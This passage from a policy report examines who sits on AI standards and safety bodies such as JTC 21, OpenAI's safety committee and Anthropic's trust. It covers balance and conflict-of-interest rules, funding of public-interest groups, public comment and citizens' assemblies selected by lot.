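A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the seats equals its share of the eligible organisations. A ratio of 2 means that its share of the seats is twice as large, and 0.5 means that it is half as large. In the invented committee of 40 firms and 27 affected groups, firms were 60% of the members but only 10% of the eligible organisations, so their ratio was 6. The affected groups were 40% of the members and 90% of the eligible organisations, so their ratio was about 0.44.

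The ratio of a group's share of members to its share of the population works well for traits found across the population, such as gender, country or type of employer. It works badly for advocates. ANEC's experts speak for consumers, and nearly everyone is a consumer, so dividing ANEC's share of JTC 21 by consumers' share of the public would give a number close to zero, however much ANEC influenced the committee's decisions.

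OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is easier to measure because the company names its members. If nobody has left, Nicole Seligman is the only woman among the five, so women have 20% of the seats. Women are about half of all adults, so the ratio of their share of seats to their share of the adult population is 0.4. If the committee should instead resemble AI researchers, and a fifth of them are women, the ratio is 1 and the committee looks representative by gender.

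#### Why small boards need another test

With five seats, the ratio also jumps around. A group that makes up 20% of the population can have a ratio of 0 or 1 but nothing in between, so one appointment can turn a board that looks exclusive into one that looks fair. A more useful question is how often chance alone would leave the group out. If each seat goes to a randomly chosen person from a large population:

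*chance of no members = (1 − group's share of the population)^number of seats*

If a group makes up 20% of the population, a randomly drawn board of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including nobody from it. The board would need 14 seats to have at least a 95% chance of including someone from the group. On a committee of 200, the chance of leaving the group out would be practically zero, so a complete absence from JTC 21 would be strong evidence that something other than chance was the cause.

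In November 2026, all four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were men. If half the people eligible were women, a random draw would produce four men about 6% of the time. If a fifth were women, it would do so 41% of the time. Four people are therefore too few to infer much from. The trustees also weren't chosen at random, so these percentages aren't the odds that Anthropic or the trustees treated women fairly.

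The OpenAI committee and the Anthropic trust together have nine members, one of them a woman, which allows a somewhat stronger test than either board alone. Nine people drawn at random from the adult population would include one woman or none only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation if the seats are meant to reflect the public. If only a fifth of the eligible people were women, the figure would be 44%, and the question would then be why the companies looked for members in a pool with so few women.

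The wider population is probably the fairer comparison for the trust, since people who choose directors needn't be AI researchers. The date of the count also matters, because the trust had a female member, Kanika Bahl, until January 2026.

The categories that are hard to apply at JTC 21 are also hard to apply to these boards. At OpenAI, a headcount might list Kolter as an academic despite his work for Gray Swan, and Christiano as a government adviser despite his years on the company's staff. A count of the Anthropic trustees by employer in early 2026 would not have reflected Cuéllar's later move into the company's management.

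## Rules on seats, interests and conflicts

Companies supplied 38% of the JTC 21 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified. That share would exceed the usual one-third limit for a single interest on an American committee writing a safety standard. JTC 21 has no such limit, because EU law calls for standards bodies to involve different interests but sets no numbers. The American limit is weaker than it sounds, because a committee can sometimes meet it just by relabelling its members.

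### Caps on interest categories

ANSI accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and requires them to follow its *Essential Requirements*. Under the current edition (ANSI, 2025), no interest category should have more than a third of the members of the group that votes on a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other standard. On a committee of 30, AI developers could therefore have up to 10 seats for a safety standard and 15 for any other.

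The organisation writing the standard defines the interest categories. It has to consider at least producers, users and general interest, and it can add others, such as labour, insurers or the "directly affected public".

ANSI calls these limits the "historical" criteria for balance, and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. AARST (2026), which writes standards on radon gas in buildings, likewise tells its committees that no category "should" exceed one-third. Under ANSI's rules, a committee that misses the limits has to look for members from the missing categories, but it doesn't have to find them. A committee with too many developers may therefore be able to finish its standard if it can document that it invited other people.

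ANSI enforces these rules mainly through paperwork. Each accredited organisation confirms every year that its procedures comply, and ANSI (2026) warned that missing the March deadline could put accreditation at risk. Guidance from ANSI (2021) allows its reviewers and auditors to ask for evidence of outreach. But nobody has to test whether one interest dominated a committee unless an affected party complains in writing. People rejected by hiring software could probably complain as affected parties if they knew the committee existed, but most won't complain, for the same reasons they didn't join the committee.

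#### How relabelling works

Suppose a committee writing a safety standard for AI has 30 voting members. Nine work for AI developers, eight for businesses that use AI, and seven for universities and consumer groups. The other six are consultants whom the developers pay to attend.

| Where the consultants are counted | AI developers | Business users | General interest | Consultants | Meets the one-third limit? |
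|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the developers | 15 (50%) | 8 (27%) | 7 (23%) | – | No |
| In general interest | 9 (30%) | 8 (27%) | 13 (43%) | – | No |
| In their own category | 9 (30%) | 8 (27%) | 7 (23%) | 6 (20%) | Yes |

The committee passes once the consultants have their own category, although nobody has joined or left and the developers still pay half the members.

ANSI doesn't let organisations create a category to avoid the balance requirements, and it typically puts a consultant in the category of the employer or sponsor she represents. In this example the developers sponsor the consultants, so the consultants belong in the developers' category and the committee fails the balance requirements.

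The answer is less clear if the developers pay the consultants for other work. ANSI defines a sponsor as an organisation that provides money specifically for someone's standards work. A consultant who earns 90% of her income advising a developer on its products, but attends the committee at her own expense, has no sponsor in this sense. Members must also disclose funding that might affect their category, which could include her advisory income, depending on how broadly the standards body reads the rule. At JTC 21, a similar choice about consultants may explain why two counts of the same committee disagree.

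Companies can also end up in more than one category without any manipulation. A bank that buys hiring software is a user and the firm that sells it is a producer, and they may want different things from a standard. But a large technology company both sells and uses AI, so it could reasonably claim either label. If half the companies on a safety standards committee counted as users and half as producers, companies could hold two-thirds of the seats without exceeding the limit in either category.

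A cap on firms' share of votes can't bring in groups that have chosen to stay away. In the hypothetical committee of 40 firms and 27 affected groups, 53 more groups would have to join to bring the firms down to a third. If none joined, 27 of the firms would have to give up their votes. Those firms could still send people to comment on drafts, and they might have more time for it than the affected groups.

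### Balance without numbers

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees of outsiders that advise the federal government. Their membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. This requirement comes closer than any other rule in this section to requiring a range of opinion. The Act would probably apply to the ten-member AI safety committee that Trump is considering, if the committee only gives advice and includes people from outside government. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's board committee, and it is unlikely to apply to SAFA.

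The agency that appoints a committee also decides what balance requires. The General Services Administration, which oversees these committees, asks agencies for a plan explaining how they will achieve balance, but it doesn't choose the members. People who think a committee is unbalanced can sue, but the results are unpredictable. In 1983 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a committee of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Groups representing people on food aid had objected, but the court accepted that the committee's job was to apply business experience to public spending. In 2008 another appeals court refused to judge the balance of a group of trade committees because it thought the law gave judges no usable standard. In 2020 a judge found that a commission on policing made up entirely of people from law enforcement had broken the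 law.

The 1983 case suggests an easy way to defend a one-sided AI committee. An agency could define the committee's task as checking the quality of safety tests, appoint only engineers from AI companies, and argue that the task doesn't require anyone else. If the committee later advised on how much risk was acceptable, the agency would be using a technical task to justify the membership of a committee that was also doing political work.

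An agency can sometimes avoid the requirement. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board under a law that lets the department exempt its committees from the Act. The members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with several civil rights leaders, though the Act may not have required that variety.

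#### Article 5 in Europe

Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's standardisation law, requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation and effective participation of stakeholders, including small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups. Article 40 of the AI Act adds that those who write its standards should seek a balanced representation of interests. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) noted that EU governments already wanted something like this while the Act was still a draft. Neither law reserves a share of seats for any group.

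The European Commission relies mostly on reports from the standards bodies. It told the Ombudsman that they report every year on how they have met Article 5. For the AI Act, they also report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of stakeholders. CEN and CENELEC can point to real efforts in JTC 21's inclusiveness task group and its newsletter. But no number of seats or votes is required, so it is hard to see what a report would have to show to count as a failure.

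The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after citation, but they must argue that it doesn't satisfy the law it supports, so an unbalanced committee wouldn't be enough by itself. The Commission has broader grounds for refusal, because it acknowledges a duty to ensure that standards bodies follow the procedures in EU law. Officials still seem unlikely to reject an otherwise good standard because too few trade unionists attended, especially when the standards are already late.

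### Reserved seats

A reserved seat avoids some of this vagueness because anyone can see whether it is filled. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that SAFA is modelled on, reserves seats for several groups.

FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors. A full board of 22 has eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker, although someone who left the industry years ago may qualify.

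The public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats, so they can block a proposal but need at least one more vote to pass one. A public governor who annoys the rest of the board may find it hard to get another term.

Federal law requires less of FINRA than its own by-laws do. Under the law, only one or more directors must represent investors and securities issuers and have no ties to brokers. But FINRA can't reduce its public seats on its own, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve changes to its rules.

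SAFA would have no such supervisor, so even if its founders copied FINRA's board, they could later remove the public seats unless the charter prevented it. Stan reports that nobody has defined SAFA's enforcement powers either, and that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Reserving seats for small firms, as FINRA does, might at least give open-source developers a vote on the rules.

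#### Two outsiders on an ethics board

US rules on research with human subjects also reserve seats. Most such studies that receive federal funding need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether researchers treat their subjects ethically. The board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule for the research it funds and can withdraw its approval of an institution's arrangements for protecting subjects.

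One person can fill both the nonscientist and unaffiliated seats, so a board may have one outsider and four insiders. The nonscientist has to attend for the full board to approve a study, but the unaffiliated member doesn't. A hospital could use its own lawyer as the nonscientist and a retired doctor from elsewhere as the unaffiliated member. That would fill both seats without putting anyone on the board who has much in common with the hospital's patients. The rule guarantees very little beyond having these members on the board.

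OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would meet the first requirement because one member, Nicole Seligman, is a lawyer. It would need a new member to meet the second, because all five current members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI would presumably choose that person too. If an outside organisation had the right to fill the seat, the member would be less dependent on OpenAI, but the company would have to trust that organisation with its secrets.

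### Targets for geography and gender

The two official scientific panels on AI have rules about where their members come from. The AI Act's panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to possible risks. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts, and Article 68 requires it to ensure "fair gender and geographical representation". The experts must also be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of their interests. The Act doesn't define "fair", and the Commission itself judges whether its selection is fair.

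The United Nations set more precise limits for its own panel in August 2025. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can have the same nationality or affiliation, so a full panel must include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China can have at most four members between them, or 10%, although most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

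Whether the UN panel's limit on members per country is too low depends on whom the panel is meant to represent. Americans and Chinese are badly under-represented if it should resemble the researchers who build frontier models. But if it should resemble the people those models affect, the limit helps by stopping two countries from taking most of the seats. Representing the people affected seems a reasonable aim, since the panel summarises evidence for governments and doesn't approve releases.

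The limit on affiliation would also be useful elsewhere. On JTC 21, for example, it would have denied seats to at least five of the seven experts who reportedly shared a line manager. A company could get around the limit by using consultants, unless the consultants had to name their clients.

Such targets are easy to check, but meeting them shows little about members' opinions or financial ties. A panel with equal numbers of men and women from 40 countries could still consist entirely of people whose research was funded by the same three companies. The AI Act's independence rule covers part of that problem, but the AI Office still has to decide when a provider's grant makes a researcher dependent on that provider.

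### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

A conflict rule can require members to declare an interest, to stay out of decisions that affect it, or to give up their seats. Each step removes more bias than the one before, but when members stay out of a decision or leave, the body also loses their knowledge.

Recusal works well when a member's conflict concerns one item among many. On a research ethics board, a scientist can leave the room while the others discuss her study and return for the next one. Paul Christiano's recusal from model evaluations at CAISI applies the same idea to a whole category of work. Recusal would be much harder on JTC 21, because nearly every clause of the risk management standard affects every company that sells high-risk AI. A Google engineer who withdrew whenever Google had an interest could take part in almost none of the drafting.

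#### The dispute over the expert-group rules

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to have transparency and balance rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise officials on policy and new laws. In its complaint to the Ombudsman, it asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and make consultants name their clients. It also wanted public access to the committee's minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. It argued that people who help write rules with legal effect should meet the standards that apply to other parts of lawmaking.

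The European Commission replied that the two kinds of group do different work. Experts in its groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it needs. It also wrote that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own rules, and that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model.

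None of the campaign group's four demands would exclude anyone, so the first objection is weaker than it would be against a ban on AI companies. The Commission's 2016 rules for expert groups also distinguish between types of member. People appointed in a personal capacity have to act independently and declare conflicts. Companies, trade unions and other organisations can join openly as organisations, and nobody expects them to be disinterested. The Commission could therefore adopt the rules for organisations without a ban.

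The Commission has a partial answer, because experts in JTC 21's working groups formally speak for themselves. They therefore look more like members appointed in a personal capacity, to whom the stricter rule applies. But employers pay many of them to attend. JTC 21 could keep these experts and their knowledge if it recorded their employers as the interests they represent.

Disclosure without exclusion therefore meets the objection about expertise, but it doesn't settle the one about money. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so publishing every draft could reduce their income. Publishing a list of experts and their employers shouldn't, because nobody would buy the list instead of a standard. ANSI already requires American standards organisations, many of which also sell their standards, to give interested parties the names, affiliations and interest categories of voting members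 on request. JTC 21 could do the same, or at least publish totals by category. When experts register, it could ask them for the consent that its code of conduct requires.

Disclosure has some drawbacks. Lobbyists would know which experts to approach, and some experts might speak less freely if their names were public. Consultants who have promised their clients confidentiality would have to choose between the client and the seat. Some good consultants might give up the seat, but the public may reasonably want to know who pays the people who help write a rule that courts treat as part of EU law.

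Disclosure also doesn't change who sits on the committee. A trade union that learns that six consultants work for one company can object on better grounds, but it has no more votes or staff than before. To reduce the company's influence, JTC 21 could follow the research ethics boards, whose members can supply information on a matter in which they have a conflict but can't take part in the review. AI companies could explain how a risk threshold would work, and other experts could then choose the threshold. It would be hard to find enough experts who have no commercial interest and understand the explanation well enough to question it.

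### Common specifications

Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw would take some decisions away from JTC 21. The University of Birmingham's summary of their report describes their proposed "twin track", in which standards bodies would keep the standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take charge where the interests of a product's provider conflict directly with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically contentious. It would adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

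Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards it requested are late, don't match the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. Yeung argued in 2025 that JTC 21's missed deadline gave the Commission a chance to step in with a more open process.

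Opponents reply that officials have neither the expertise nor the time. The European Commission has provided some evidence against the claim about expertise. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, and the Commission concluded that it had enough expertise to assess the final versions without outside consultants. It also made a judgement that required more than legal training, finding that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, was unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses.

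But reviewing a draft is much easier than writing one. When the Commission replied in February 2026, seven officials were registered to follow JTC 21. Two of them were less active, and none takes part in the drafting. A dozen people can spot a vague test in a document that 200 others have worked on, but they might struggle to write the test themselves. Officials would probably have to ask the same company engineers for help. The Commission would then decide whose advice to take, and unlike a JTC 21 convenor, it answers to the European Parliament.

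Starting again could delay the rules further, and companies would lose work they had already begun to rely on. But delay is also one of the legal grounds for common specifications, so the committee's slowness strengthens the case for replacing it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

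Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of the French AI standards committee, is more optimistic about standards work. She accepts many of the criticisms but thinks that standards can still help engineers understand fundamental rights, provided that people with the relevant expertise take part. She would change who writes the standards and what they have to consider. That would preserve the committee's technical knowledge, but it depends on rights experts having the time and money to attend.

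Yeung and Shaw's division also needs a test for borderline cases, and they call for more work on one. Standards bodies should set the format of an event log, and the Commission should decide how much risk people have to accept, but JTC 21's documents often mix the two kinds of decision. A standard on data quality may specify both how to measure error rates and how large a difference between groups is tolerable. The Commission could set the tolerable difference and leave the measurement method to the committee. This would require fewer officials than writing the whole document.

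### California's rules for private assessors

Two laws that California passed in September 2026 regulate the ties between outside firms that assess AI systems and the companies they assess. Neither law requires an assessor's staff or board to represent the public or any particular interest.

SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. Under the final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an assessor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control or management of the company it assesses. The company can pay the assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending assessors or ending their designation, and must consider conflicts that impair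 independence as one of the grounds.

The law sets one membership rule, for the working groups that help the agency identify standards. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law lists consumer, labour and civil society organisations only among those the agency can consult as appropriate. The engineers from competing companies may stop any one company from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but they share an interest in assessments that are cheap and easy to pass.

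An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, would have protected AI companies from some lawsuits if a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" had certified their models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version, described by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law does neither, and it doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A weak assessor is therefore less dangerous than it would have been under the 2025 version, because its approval gives a company less protection.

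AB 1405 goes further on conflicts. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

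Reasonable pay for an audit doesn't count as a conflict by itself. An assessor that gets 80% of its income from one AI developer could therefore argue that it meets the rule, even though losing that client might put it out of business. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's. The profession's rules are well established, but accountants wrote them mainly for financial audits.

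The final version also drops a rule in earlier drafts that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the law as passed, individual auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit, but they can start as soon as it ends. This leaves a gap like the one Cuéllar's move exposed at Anthropic.

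## Funding, public comment and selection by lot

Reserving a seat for consumers doesn't provide funding for the person who fills it. Grants lower the cost of taking part, and public comment lets people contribute without joining. With selection by lot, the organisers go further and approach people who would never have volunteered.

### Paying people to take part

The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, the environment, workers and small firms in European standards work. The European Commission reported their average yearly grants in its reply to the Ombudsman, and CEN counted the committees and other groups open to each of them in 2025. Dividing each organisation's grant by its number of groups gives a rough idea of how much funding it has per group.

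| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly grant | CEN groups open to it | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |

The grants cover every subject from toys to cement, and pay for policy work and publicity as well as experts. At ANEC's average of €6,400 per group, the expert who told Gornet about spending 300 hours a year on one working group would earn about €21 an hour, with nothing left for travel or an office. ANEC doesn't spread its money evenly, and many of the 215 groups need little attention in a given year, but it can only cover AI properly by neglecting other subjects.

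This EU money pays for a real presence on JTC 21, where funded groups lead the working group on risk management and the task group on inclusiveness. The four organisations can also file a formal opinion on a draft. CEN received 57 of these opinions across all its subjects in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable. A committee must consider and reply to an unfavourable opinion, but can then carry on.

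Whether the funding is keeping up depends on the starting year. The Commission points out that its grants to the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023. ANEC (2025) says its EU funding is about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, although it has more work to do. ANEC has an obvious interest in choosing a starting year that shows a decline.

In 2025 the Commission evaluated the EU's standardisation law and found that grants covered most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggled with the length and expense of the process, the way standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills. They also had trouble contributing to international standards and thought that patchy participation in individual countries weakened them at European level. More money would help with the expense but would not give any of the four a vote.

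ANEC is trying to get around that with charitable money from the European AI & Society Fund, which paid for a task force that prepares consumer advocates to join their countries' AI committees. ETUC reports that the task force started in February 2025 with nine members from eight countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain. Those eight countries have just over half of the EU's people, so their national bodies could together block a draft in a ballot of EU members. One consumer advocate on a committee full of companies won't decide how Germany votes, but she can object before the vote is settled.

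#### The inclusiveness task group

Small Business Standards and ETUC proposed JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023. The group's best-known product is a newsletter explaining which drafts are under way and when people can comment, which is useful because drafts are confidential until the public enquiry. The newsletter had just over 100 subscribers when the task group described its plans in CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, and about 500 when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman.

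In April 2025 the group also held an online workshop with the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, where the editors of the risk management standard explained its structure to civil society groups and heard their views. These groups could take part without first joining a national committee, but only by invitation. AFNOR is preparing EU-funded training for current and future JTC 21 members, which should shorten the long learning period that newcomers describe.

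ETUC reported in February 2026 that 146 of the 195 eligible participants had answered the task group's questionnaire, and that a summary was available on JTC 21's website. That 75% response rate is good for a voluntary survey, but it isn't high enough to settle the dispute over industry's share. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry, the share of all 195 from outside industry could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on the 49 who didn't answer.

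The group had also planned to give the working groups indicators for judging their own inclusiveness. After the survey it proposed further measures, but the Commission said these were on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has adopted them. A task group can inform people and make suggestions, but it can't slow a meeting schedule that suits full-time standards staff.

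#### Does public money bring its own bias?

An organisation that relies on the Commission for most of its budget has a reason not to annoy it. The effect on individual drafts is probably small, since the Commission doesn't write them and has little stake in most clauses. ANEC has also complained publicly about its funding. A funded group would find it more awkward to argue that standards bodies shouldn't handle fundamental rights at all, because winning that argument might end its grant.

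The rules on who can receive money seem to matter more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires an organisation for small firms to have a mandate from non-profit business groups in at least two-thirds of the member states to qualify for funding. This requirement gives the organisation a decent claim to speak for its members, but it also favours old federations with branches everywhere. People whom a welfare agency's software has wrongly accused of fraud have no such federation, and none of the four funded interests quite matches theirs. 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part in JTC 21, though neither is one of the four funded organisations.

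The Commission also decides what the money is meant to achieve. It is revising the standardisation law, with the stated aim of making the process "faster and more accessible, in particular for SMEs and startups" (quoted in ECOS, 2025). That statement doesn't mention consumers or workers. A public consultation on the revision closed on 17 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Commission officials told JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, so paying for more experts could make the process both faster and more inclusive.

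Several funders would be safer than one, and grants fixed for several years would be safer than grants that come up for renewal during a dispute. But even a badly designed grant is easier to check than clients' payments to consultants. The Commission publishes what it pays ANEC, while JTC 21's consultants don't have to name their clients.

### Commenting without joining

People can comment on a draft European standard during its public enquiry without paying a membership fee or attending meetings. They still have to get hold of a long technical document, understand it and propose better wording, which is a lot to ask of someone who isn't paid to do it.

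The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, is the best test so far. It ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the countries, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National deadlines can fall before the European one, as ETUC warned.

The British page for the draft, BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, showed 23 comments, while the whole enquiry received 1,288. Other British comments may have come later or gone through BSI's own committee, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, 23 is not many for a country of nearly 70 million people, and most comments may come from people who already follow the work.

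German speakers who waited for a translation were at a further disadvantage. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the German version on 20 February, a month after the European enquiry had closed, and took comments until 20 April. The draft cost at least €149.80, although DIN normally lets people read drafts free online during the comment period. People who commented on the translation could perhaps influence Germany's vote in the next round, but they had missed the round in which countries could still ask for technical changes.

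#### What happened to the draft

The draft failed because too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The working group met in London to discuss the disputed comments, and a second vote followed. The dates on *SRPS EN 18286* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), suggest that this vote ran from 14 May to 11 June. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June.

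If the countries had voted yes in January, CEN and CENELEC could have skipped the second vote, even if the countries had attached a thousand comments. Because the countries refused, the text had to be reviewed again.

Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft with the approved standard, but they can't easily trace a change to a particular comment, because CEN and CENELEC keep committees' working documents internal. For example, the two scope statements are nearly identical, but the draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, and the approved version leaves out "improvement". Someone may have asked for the deletion, or the editor may have been tidying the sentence. The standard's requirements could have changed much more than its scope statement.

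#### Why the scope is hard to reopen

Many people have already agreed to a draft by the time the public sees it. JTC 21 approves a project's scope separately from its text, so widening the scope requires another approval. For the AI Act's standards, the Commission also checks each draft before the enquiry begins. A commenter who thinks the document deals with the wrong problem is therefore asking the experts, the countries and the Commission to change what they have already agreed to.

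A committee would usually tell that commenter to propose a separate standard. But ETUC reported in November 2025 that CEN and CENELEC had stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had completed their enquiries and the working groups had dealt with the comments. A second enquiry is also slow. The timetable in CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) allows five weeks for editing, eight for translation and twelve for the ballot.

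Under a change planned for early 2027, a standard will be able to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry if the committee has considered all the comments and agreed to no technical changes, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. A committee that is already late would then have a reason to turn down a good suggestion, because accepting it would delay publication by months.

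There is better evidence about whose comments change government rules than about whose comments change standards. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 30 American federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, then compared the proposed rule with the final one. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, particularly when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The researchers found little sign that other groups had similar influence. Agencies didn't necessarily favour businesses, whose comments may have been better informed. But the findings suggest that an open consultation can reproduce the imbalance of a committee, since the same organisations have staff to write the comments.

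### Choosing people by lot

In selection by lot, organisers invite people from a random sample of addresses or phone numbers to join a panel, often called a citizens' assembly. The organisers usually pay members a fee and cover their travel. Members hear from experts before they discuss the question and make recommendations.

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues put the usual acceptance rate at 2% to 5% in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and picked 110 people from about 1,700 volunteers. Volunteers tend to be better educated than the public, so picking from them purely at random would bring back much of the skew that the random invitations were meant to remove.

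Organisers therefore draw a second time, with quotas for traits such as age, gender, education and region. The quotas make the panel look like the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose 100 people volunteer for ten places, only 20 are non-graduates, and half the places must go to non-graduates. Each non-graduate then has a 25% chance of selection and each graduate about 6%. No algorithm can avoid this gap while meeting the quota. When the quotas cover several traits, however, organisers can meet them in many ways, some much fairer to individuals than others.

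#### How the algorithm works

Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm selects a whole panel at once instead of picking people one at a time. It assigns probabilities to panels that meet every quota, making the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

Suppose five people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person from the city and one from the countryside. Only three panels qualify: Ana and Eve, Ben and Eve, or Cara and Dev. A simple method is to pick one of the two non-graduates at random and then find a graduate who fits.

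| Volunteer | Education | Home | Chance if a non-graduate is picked first | Chance under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Graduate | City | 25% | 33% |
| Ben | Graduate | City | 25% | 33% |
| Cara | Graduate | Countryside | 50% | 33% |
| Dev | Non-graduate | City | 50% | 33% |
| Eve | Non-graduate | Countryside | 50% | 67% |

The algorithm gives each of the three panels a one-in-three chance, which raises the lowest individual chance from 25% to 33%. The quotas make an equal 40% chance for everyone impossible, because Eve sits on every panel that includes Ana or Ben and her chance must equal the sum of theirs.

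Real pools contain far too many possible panels to list, so the software starts with a few and adds panels that would improve the chances of the volunteers least likely to be selected, until no further panel would help. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten assemblies and found that an earlier method left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. Organisers had used the new algorithm for more than 40 assemblies when the paper came out.

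#### What the quotas miss

The second draw can only correct imbalances in traits that the organisers measured. Suppose that 30% of the public is keenly interested in AI and that 8% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Keenly interested people would then make up 63% of the volunteers. If interest in AI is unrelated to age, education and the other quota traits, they would also make up about 63% of the panel, even if the panel matched the census on every quota trait.

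Organisers can add a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and matched the panel to a national poll. An AI assembly could do the same using surveys such as Pew's. But volunteers may adjust their answers if they guess which ones will get them selected, and somebody has to decide which attitude matters. A quota based on worry about jobs, for example, may not make the panel representative in its worry about losing control of AI.

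Even so, selection by lot has a much better starting point than a standards committee. Invitations reach people who have never heard of JTC 21, and a fee and free childcare cover part of the cost of taking part. People who distrust all official bodies will probably still ignore the invitation.

#### Public panels on AI

Governments and companies have tried several versions of this for AI, and none appears to have agreed in advance to follow the results. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss what the EU should do about AI and make advisory recommendations.

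Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab works with larger samples of people, who meet online in small groups. In 2023 it ran a forum for Meta in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2025 it ran another, on AI agents, with members of the public in the United States and India. Several companies were involved, including Meta and Microsoft. Companies promised only to consider the participants' views, not to act on them.

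OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used surveys. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own written rules, and changed some of the rules, choosing which ones itself. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and it later added one of them, on disability rights, to the principles it uses in training. The respondents never met as a panel to question experts, but their answers had a traceable effect. The Belgian panel's effect is harder to trace, although its discussions were better.

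#### Could a panel advise a safety review board?

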